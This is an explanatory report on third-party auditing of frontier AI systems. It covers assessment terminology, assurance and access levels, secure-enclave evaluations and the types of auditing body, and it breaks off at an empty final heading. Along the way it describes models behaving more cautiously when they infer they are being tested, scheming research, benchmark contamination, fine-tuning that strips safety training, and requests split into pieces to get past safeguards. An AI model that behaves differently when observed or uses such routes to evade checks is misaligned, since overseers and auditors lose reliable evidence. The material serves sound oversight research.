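# Third-party auditing of advanced AI systems: institutional design, standards and shared costs

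## What a third-party audit is and why it is wanted for AI

In a third-party audit, a body independent of both an organisation and its customers systematically examines whether the organisation's claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. Listed companies have their accounts audited every year, and independent laboratories do something similar for children's toys and vacuum cleaner batteries. In artificial intelligence, the organisations to be audited are the companies that train advanced models, above all the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and concluded that audits of frontier AI in the full sense did not yet exist, only a growing variety of outside tests and reviews.

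### The terms, applied to one claim

Suppose a developer publicly claims that its chatbot's safeguard blocks requests for help in making a biological weapon. The safeguard combines training that teaches the model to refuse with a filter that screens its answers. Various people may want to check the claim, and the kind of assessment they carry out depends on their relation to the developer. The usual terms for these kinds of assessment come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard for all types of testing and certification from the international bodies ISO and IEC.

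An assessment is first-party when the developer's own staff attack the safeguard, or when a consultant does so on the developer's behalf and under its control. The rule about consultants matters in AI because outsiders mostly test under confidential contracts, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A hospital that tests the safeguard before buying access to the model performs a second-party assessment, because it has an interest as a user. A third-party assessor must be independent of the developer and have no such interest. ISO/IEC count some regulators as second parties because they represent consumers, whereas Brundage and colleagues count government testers of AI as third parties.

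An evaluation is any measurement or analysis of the behaviour of an AI system or the organisation running it. Someone who sends the chatbot a thousand dangerous requests and counts how many it answers has evaluated the safeguard. The result is a number, but nobody has yet judged whether it is good enough or relevant to the developer's claim.

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Here an outsider would have to establish that the published block rate comes from the version customers actually use, that the test requests resemble those of a determined attacker, and that the filter runs for every customer, including any the developer has quietly exempted. ISO/IEC use the term more narrowly, for past events and results, and use "validation" for confirming that a claim about future use is plausible. A claim that a safeguard "blocks" requests is partly about past results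 and partly about future use.

An audit adds written requirements, called audit criteria, which the parties set before the work starts. The criteria may come from law, industry practice, or the developer's safety framework, the published document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. An auditor of the safeguard would check the claim and also examine who can switch the filter off, whether anyone reads the alerts, and what the staff did the last time an attack succeeded. Brundage and colleagues want audits both to verify claims and to assess developers against criteria, because with verification alone, a developer that claimed only to have "thought about safety" before release would easily pass.

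People often call any outside test an audit. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to this in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. He separates producing facts (such as by trying to break a filter) from analysing evidence (reading the developer's whole argument and judging whether it holds). The two jobs probably need different skills, and Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the relevant facts. This is a good reason to use the word "audit" more carefully, but it does not count against audits in which one body weighs facts that others have gathered. Some outside work involves no scrutiny of claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, lists supplying extra expertise and capacity during busy periods of testing as one function of outside assessors.

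A written statement that the safeguard has been judged to meet the requirements is a declaration if the developer makes it and a certification if a third party does. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the American standards agency NIST, explains that declarations generally suit products whose failure would do little harm, or markets with suitable penalties and ways of withdrawing bad products. A failed safeguard against biological weapons could do very great harm, which is a reason to want more than a declaration. Accreditation is a formal finding that the auditing or certifying body is itself competent and impartial. The accreditor examines that body, not the safeguard, and the finding covers only specific tasks, so accreditation for electrical goods does not show that a laboratory can test chatbots.

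### How outside scrutiny of AI grew

Academic researchers did much of the early auditing. They studied algorithms in products already on the market, usually with no more access than an ordinary user has. Testing before release came later, and two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now do a good deal of it.

A few private groups come up often in discussions of AI auditing. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems and informs the public about them. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend, which is called scheming. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory, led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, that studies how models behave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)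 promotes auditing and works on standards for it, but conducts no audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026. It had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million by then, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). One of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes its own AI standards and so has a commercial interest in audits.

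At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had access only to what the public could see. They tested models far more often than they examined companies, and their evaluations were not ongoing, so a developer could update its system the following week without another review. Some work had begun to go further. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models committing sabotage was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. METR (2026) did a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, again using an unredacted report.

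During 2026 the work moved further inside the companies. METR published an assessment of how far AI research at Anthropic had accelerated by October. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier companies. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. American developers that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

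### Why published information is not enough

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing the model's properties and risks, and anyone can try the product. In the running example, a reader of the system card might learn that the safeguard stopped 98% of test requests, but probably not which requests these were, how hard the testers tried, or whether the developer left out a test with worse results.

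Some of this detail ought to remain secret. A full account of what the filter catches would also show people how to get around it, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse AI to make chemical or biological weapons. Other facts concern systems that outsiders never use. A developer may run its most dangerous model only in-house, or sell selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and testing the public chatbot won't reveal either.

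An auditor can get around the difficulty by reading the secret material and publishing only a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", but does not mean it as a criticism. Readers cannot retrace the reasoning, so they have to take the conclusion on trust, relying on what they know about the auditor, such as who pays it, what it saw, and who would notice if it did poor work. Most of the hard choices in designing an audit system follow from this reliance on trust.

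Even a reader with full access would often need expert help. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people inside the company used its models. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which could still be true. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring, some of which METR had seen through other collaborations. Few members of the public could have made METR's criticism,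 and none could have checked the evidence behind the report.

The people who decide whether the safeguard is good enough also have a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that wants to release the model before its rivals do. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated so much of its authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the plane's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

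Another argument for third-party audits is commercial. A careless developer can make the same claims about its safeguards as a careful one while spending less on them. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay more for the careful developer's product. A credible audit would let them see the difference, and it would spare each hospital or bank from repeating tests that few of them have the staff to run. It would also help insurers, who need comparable information before they can price a risk.

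There is less evidence on how much outsiders find that developers miss. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK and US institutes found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. This is decent evidence that a second look catches defects, but it does not show whether audits reduce harm. The argument for audits also comes largely from people close to the field. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of the auditing.

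### When an audit lends false comfort

Sceptics worry that audits could leave people worse off by giving them unwarranted confidence. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors while committing fraud. Accountants speak of an "expectations gap" because the public takes a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, while the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, accept that auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate deception.

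Readers could easily misunderstand AI audits in the same way. The criteria may be narrower than readers suppose. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element. An auditor who tested the chatbot's safeguard only in English would leave a similar gap, and a reader who saw the word "passed" might not notice it. The measurement may also be poor. Researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, write in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

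An AI model may respond differently to a tester than to an ordinary user, a source of error with no real counterpart in accounting. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user to be, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI laboratories. If the chatbot refuses more readily when it recognises a tester, the measured block rate will be too high. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Steinhardt told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field does not know how to solve the problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed.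 Steinhardt doubts that random sampling is enough, because it does not reveal new problems before they happen.

Chiodo also fears that auditors who work in a developer's offices will befriend the staff and soften their criticism. No standard has yet been agreed for what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves, so two auditors can both report that a developer passed and mean quite different things.

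These weaknesses do harm only when an audit's conclusion is stronger than the work behind it and somebody acts on that conclusion, such as a hospital that drops its own tests or a regulator that stops looking. The sceptics would be right about a system in which developers chose the tests, auditors needed the developers' goodwill for access, published verdicts omitted their scope, and buyers and officials treated those verdicts as settling the matter. Much of this was already true at the end of 2025, when evaluators depended on goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and public reporting was sparse. Buyers and governments can still decide whether to treat the verdicts as settling the matter.

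An audit should also be compared with what people would otherwise rely on, which is usually the developer's word. A weak audit does harm when it leads people to place more trust in a system than they would have on the developer's word alone. It does no harm when the auditor publishes its doubts, as METR did in May 2026. To reduce the remaining risk, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much assurance each finding provides and what assumptions it rests on, and withdraw the finding once those assumptions fail. The assumptions behind a finding about the safeguard could fail as soon as the developer retrains the model or changes the filter.

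## Setting the scope, the level of assurance and the access

Before an audit starts, someone must decide which risks and which parts of the company it will cover, how sure the auditor must be of the conclusion, and what the auditor may see. These choices constrain one another. For example, an auditor who has three weeks and access only to the public chatbot can conclude little about a whole company.

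### Which risks to cover

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk. Intentional misuse is the use of a system to do harm, such as committing fraud or building a weapon. Unintended system behaviour includes accidents, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files, and systems pursuing goals nobody intended. Information security concerns tampering and theft, such as the theft of customers' data or the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence, psychosis and self-harm.

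They tested the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms. Every incident fitted except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did no very significant harm. This is a reasonable check for reported harms, but it reveals little about rare catastrophes or unnoticed thefts. They limited the list to harms that can be linked directly to what a company did or failed to do, and deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they leave analysis to AI.

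The audit criteria can narrow the scope without anyone intending it. When Brundage and colleagues compared their list with existing rules, they found that developers' own policies covered information security fully and the other three categories only in part. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, left out emergent social phenomena. An auditor who judged a chatbot company only against those laws could pass it without asking whether the product encourages self-harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly built system of assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. An audit report should at least name the categories it leaves out.

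### Why auditing one part can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything it examines and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. All four could occur in an audit of the chatbot with the biological weapons safeguard.

Developers have many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners, copies adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If a developer gives a drug company a preview without the safety filter so that its chemists can get answers, a sound filter in the public chatbot is poor evidence about the developer as a whole.

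A product can also become riskier while its weights stay the same. A month after the audit, the developer might give the chatbot a web search tool, relax the filter to reduce false alarms, or route some users to a different model at busy times. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the website of Canada's innovation ministry, asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested. Readers who also know what the developer is running now can then spot a mismatch.

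Testing parts of an AI system separately can understate or overstate the risk of the whole. The model may refuse a complete question about a pathogen but answer five harmless-looking pieces of it in separate chats, or an agent built on the model may cause harm by combining tool calls that each look harmless. Conversely, a model with dangerous capabilities may pose little risk inside a product with strong controls, so an auditor who tested only the model would overstate the danger.

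The remaining error is to audit the public product but not the servers that store the model's weights. The product may have logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring while the servers are poorly defended. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter, whatever block rate the auditor measured. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, and they suspect there are many more cases.

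They therefore want the lead auditor to consider the models and systems, the computing hardware and the company's governance together. They include hardware because an unannounced training run or in-house deployment still uses chips, and records of chip use may reveal it. Evidence about governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, for example by showing who wrote a risk report and what that person stood to gain from a release.

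The argument for a company-wide scope is convincing, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit well. There is no accepted method for combining test results, a hardware inventory and dozens of interviews into one judgement of a company's risk, and Brundage and colleagues call for research to develop one. For now, a company-wide scope mainly gives the auditor permission to look anywhere and a duty to say what was left out. Narrower audits are still useful if their conclusions cover only what the auditor examined.

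### How sure the auditor must be

Accountants already have standard terms for levels of assurance. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, an engagement gives either reasonable or limited assurance. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, explains that reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. That risk never falls to zero. For limited assurance, the practitioner collects less evidence.

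The wording of a report shows which level of assurance it gives. According to FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, a reasonable assurance report states a positive conclusion, such as "the safeguard meets the criteria in all material respects". In a limited assurance report, the practitioner writes that they have found nothing to suggest that the safeguard fails to meet the criteria. A lay reader may not notice much difference between the two conclusions, though the second rests on much less work. ICAEW's *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024) notes that the distinction is often poorly understood even in business.

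Brundage and colleagues extend this scale with their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to limited assurance and AAL-2 to reasonable assurance. The two higher levels are for readers who worry that the developer may be lying. A high level means confidence in the conclusion, whether or not it favors the developer, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

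| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of the company's statements, including those about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic safeguard failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents. No intentional concealment |
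| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs and data; compute records; decision records; staff across several functions | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from policy in the areas examined. No sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment and corner-cutting, including undisclosed major training runs |
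| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | That well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it had reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

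The largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An auditor at AAL-2 works from samples, so a developer could hide a risky model in an unsampled part of the company. At AAL-3, everything is in scope by default, and the auditor reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, including several separately chosen teams, rewards for whistleblowers, and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this level might one day be necessary to verify compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

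In January 2026 they judged only AAL-1 achievable straight away. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting intellectual property and standardising methods. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, and suggested that these levels could possibly be reached in early 2027 and late 2027 respectively, but only if large investments began soon. They advised making AAL-1 the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 the near-term goal for the leaders, for instance companies that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year.

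One weakness of the scale is that a single number covers time, access, methods and the auditor's independence. An auditor might have deep access to one model for two weeks but receive no governance records. That audit would provide more assurance than AAL-1 implies but less than AAL-2 does. Anyone relying on the result should ask for a list of what the auditor saw, as well as the level.

### What each kind of access can settle

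As far as was publicly known in early 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models mostly used black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors needed more. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings. White-box access opens all of them, including the weights, and lets the auditor train the model further. The paper coined "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, data and internal test results.

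Their main point was that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, cannot prove that none exists. A chatbot that refuses a thousand dangerous requests may answer the next one. Auditors' habits also shape which requests they try, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for any informative audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system, works regardless of the model's internals, and exposes fewer secrets. The paper also calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, a claim that is harder to defend now that models can respond differently to testers. Otherwise the two positions are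 compatible, since both accept that queries are useful. The open question is when an auditor needs more access.

An auditor can query the chatbot to see how its safeguard behaves, but the results depend a good deal on which version the auditor can use. Queries with the filter on test the product, while queries with the filter off test the model's own refusals. A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, shows how much help a user could get if both the filter and the refusals failed. An auditor with access only to the public product cannot measure this upper limit, and the product's rate limits may leave too few answers for sound statistics, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

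A model's outputs do not show why it produced them. A model that gives useless advice about growing a pathogen may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. The model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, can help the auditor tell which. So can the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, which show how likely it was to give a dangerous answer that did not appear in the test. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Casper and colleagues noted that the explanations language models give for their answers tend not to match how the models reached them.

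An auditor who can read a model's activations, the internal signals it produces while processing a request, can look for information that the model represents but does not include in its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect cases in which it did not. If the activations contain no trace of whether the user revealed a conservative or liberal outlook, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat the two groups differently. Methods for reading activations are imperfect, and researchers are still developing them.

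An auditor with access to the weights can change the model and test what it can do afterwards. Researchers have almost completely undone models' safety training by fine-tuning them (training them a little further) on a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning therefore shows what a thief, or a customer allowed to train the chatbot's model, could get it to do. The auditor can also calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards a dangerous answer. The resulting requests often contain strings of gibberish that no human tester would think of typing.

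Training records help explain where a problem came from. They may show that the developer left dangerous biology papers in the training data, or that the data included the auditor's test questions. Researchers who searched widely used datasets have found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Outsiders still rarely get access to these records. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research meeting, reports that evaluators often have limited visibility into how developers build their models.

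To detect a model the company hasn't disclosed, the auditor needs compute accounts, which are records of how the company used its chips. If these show far more computing than the declared training runs and products would need, there may be an undisclosed model. Compute accounting is technically hard, and at the lower assurance levels auditors will probably have to take much of it on trust.

Documents such as decision logs, incident reports and board minutes show what the company knew and who decided to go ahead. Interviews show whether staff follow the written procedures. For example, the engineer on the night shift may never have read the rules for responding to a biological weapons alert, even if those rules look excellent.

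Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate form of access. Some evaluators get no access before release and others get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is hardly long enough to design tests for a particular model, find bugs in the tests and rerun them. Better access and more time should reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, so developers have their own reason to offer both.

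The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. AL1, for minor updates or low-risk models, lets evaluators query the model and gives them minimal information. AL2, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, adds some access to the model's internals and substantial information. AL3 gives full access, for instance when the decision to release depends on the results. Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match the code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but this is their interpretation, not an official one. AL3 describes the access an evaluator receives, unlike the similarly named AAL-3, which describes how far to believe an auditor's conclusion.

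Papers also differ in how they use the colour terms for access. Casper and colleagues class output probabilities as grey-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues list a similar output under the "black-box" access of AAL-1. A contract should list the actual permissions, because a promise of "grey-box access" could easily lead to a dispute.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about giving auditors deep access. An outsider may be able to work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An auditor who learns how to get around a chatbot's filter could leak the method, and one who works for several developers may carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from their competitors.

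Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data, by design or by accident, and inflate later scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models.

The oldest way to protect a developer's secrets during an audit is to have the auditors work in the developer's building on monitored computers, so that nothing sensitive leaves. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities on site, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site auditors can read sensitive documents and run almost any test, but travel is expensive and the developer may be able to watch what they try. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs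 of every file opened, and permissions limited to what each person needs. Non-disclosure agreements add a legal penalty for leaks.

Remote access can come close to this. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. In one variant, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and then submits them to run on the real one. Deciding which results are safe to release is difficult because some apparently harmless numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else rules on the objection.

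Another approach is to split the audit team. In company mergers, a "clean team" reads confidential information but stays out of decisions in which it could misuse what it learned. Similarly, one biologist on an AI audit could read the developer's account of how someone might make a weapon, while a colleague inspects the security of the weights without seeing that account. The lead auditor still needs at least a summary from every part of the team, because if nobody sees how the findings fit together, the team may repeat the errors that a company-wide audit is supposed to avoid.

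A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer chip, lets the developer and the auditor run a test together without showing each other their material. The chip encrypts its memory with a temporary key that even the computer's owner cannot read. It also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both parties check that this fingerprint matches the one they expect before sending in the weights and the test questions. The enclave runs the code both have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down. If the software is sound, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to spy on the test.

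Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, as described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The transfers and the computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

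In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, this time with real secrets on both sides. AVERI used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the software, announced in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

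The protection was incomplete. Google developed the model and also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. They also could not inspect all of Gemini's code, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The pilot ran on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the 2024 team had warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets. The technical report on the pilot, written largely by staff of the participating organisations, contains no scores for the model.

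The pilot is still good evidence that two organisations can run a private test of a commercial model. The evaluators worked only with questions and answers, so they could not examine the model's internals. OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, have used the same software to let outsiders analyse a non-public training dataset without revealing it, so the approach can extend beyond queries. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. Until that takes less time, on-site work looks like the more practical way to get deep access.

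### A worked choice for one claim

Suppose the developer wants hospitals and officials to rely on this claim: "Our safeguard prevents every customer from getting serious help in making a biological weapon."

The scope has to cover misuse and every version of the model that a customer can reach, including previews, versions that customers may fine-tune and versions available to accounts exempt from the filter. Theft of the weights falls outside the literal claim, which covers only customers, but many readers would assume that a company with a "safe" model has protected it from theft. The auditor should either inspect the storage of the weights or state near the top of the report that nobody did. The audit can exclude emotional dependence and accidents, but the report should state that it does.

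AAL-1 would be too weak to support the word "every" in the claim, because whether an exemption exists depends on what staff do in practice, and the auditor would mostly take the company's word for that. A reader who suspects the developer of hiding an unfiltered version needs AAL-3, which was not available in January 2026. AAL-2 is the sensible choice, though it will take months. A developer that needs a result sooner could make a narrower claim at AAL-1, such as how the public chatbot's safeguard performed in three weeks of attacks in English and Mandarin.

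For AAL-2, the auditor should be able to query each version with the filter on and off, use a helpful-only model, and read the chain of thought and some internal signals. If customers can fine-tune the model, the auditor must be able to do so too. The auditor also needs the list of exemptions, a sample of alerts with the staff's responses, and interviews with whoever grants exemptions and whoever reads the alerts. Comparing statistical patterns in the models' answers can help confirm that the tested versions are the ones on sale. A copy of the weights would add risk and provide little further evidence for this claim. Compute records could help the auditor look for missing versions, but a sample of them cannot prove that the list of versions is complete.

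Two biologists could read the developer's misuse scenarios on site while the rest of the team sees only a summary. The auditor's own questions should go through an enclave if one is available. If not, the developer may see them, so the auditor should replace them before the next audit.

If the safeguard passes, the report might state that it met the agreed criteria in the five versions the developer listed, and that the auditor relied on the developer's statement that customers could reach no others. If a sixth version turned up, the hospitals could no longer assume that the safeguard met the criteria in every version customers could reach.

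## Choosing the kind of body that audits

Five kinds of body could audit the chatbot's safeguard: a commercial firm that the developer hires, a non-profit evaluator, a government AI institute, a private body licensed by the state, or an industry regulator under public supervision. The same biologist or security engineer might work for any of them, but the bodies differ in what they can make a developer show them and what they can do when the developer falls short.

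### Commercial firms and non-profits

A commercial firm hired by a developer gets all its authority from the contract and may see only what the contract lists. After a bad result it can write an unfavourable report, refuse to sign a favourable one or resign, but it cannot stop a release. It can hire quickly because it can pay market salaries and grow with demand. Its typical failure is leniency. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who should audit advanced AI, attributes this leniency to auditors wanting the company they audit to choose them again.

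The American developers that promised the White House they would hire auditors by 31 December will probably start with private organisations of this kind. In September the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) said that safety claims still rested entirely on evaluations by developers or by vendors they had selected. That overstates the case a little, since government institutes also test models. Laws can create steady work for audit firms. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). But unless a law also sets out what the auditor may see, the firm has to negotiate access with its own client.

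A non-profit evaluator such as METR or Transluce can study a public model without being appointed, but it needs an invitation to examine anything non-public. Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, as Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy explain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The evaluator's main way to put pressure on a company is to publish its findings, as METR did when it judged that Anthropic's risk report did not support its own conclusion. Small research groups can change their methods quickly, but they grow only as fast as their funding. Their most likely failure is that they may ask gentler questions for fear of losing access, even if nobody tells them to, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

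### Government AI institutes

A government that sets up an AI institute can also close it or change its mission. In 2025, a new US administration replaced "safety" in its institute's name with "standards and innovation".

The British and American institutes are arms of the state, but they have mostly tested models because developers agreed to it, so their access depends on goodwill much as a non-profit's does. They have more options than a non-profit after a bad result, because they can alert other parts of government that have legal powers. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive for the problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers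 Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Technology executives also complained that the government was acting ad hoc. This risk is typical of putting the state in charge, since it may be strict one month and indifferent the next, depending on who holds office. Public bodies are also slow to expand. Stein and colleagues describe public bodies' resources as inflexible and expect the bodies to build expertise mainly on issues the public cares about.

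### Private bodies with a state licence

The European Union relies on notified bodies to assess many risky products. A member state checks that a private organisation is competent and designates it. A manufacturer then picks one from the list, pays it and shows it the design files and the factory. Where the law requires a certificate before sale, the notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing, suspending or withdrawing the certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies assess some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain medical devices, but not general-purpose models.

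California's version is much weaker. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which are AI auditors that a state agency has designated as experts in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria. The agency must also decide when to suspend or terminate a designation, for example after misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the law gives IVOs no power to demand access or impose penalties. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

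The law firm Pillsbury described an earlier draft of the bill that would have given certified developers a defence against some civil claims, which would have been a strong reason to seek certification. The software trade association BSA welcomed the removal of a proposed state commission in August but still called the framework premature. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, presents the voluntary approach as flexible.

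A licence therefore matters far less than whether developers need the licence holder's approval. An IVO has about as much power over a developer as any other hired firm, but it also has a state designation. Readers may mistake that designation for an endorsement of the model, so the law requires the agency to publish a prominent statement that it endorses no AI system. Where approval is compulsory, as in Europe, the auditing body is more likely to fail by doing only what the rules require.

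### An industry regulator

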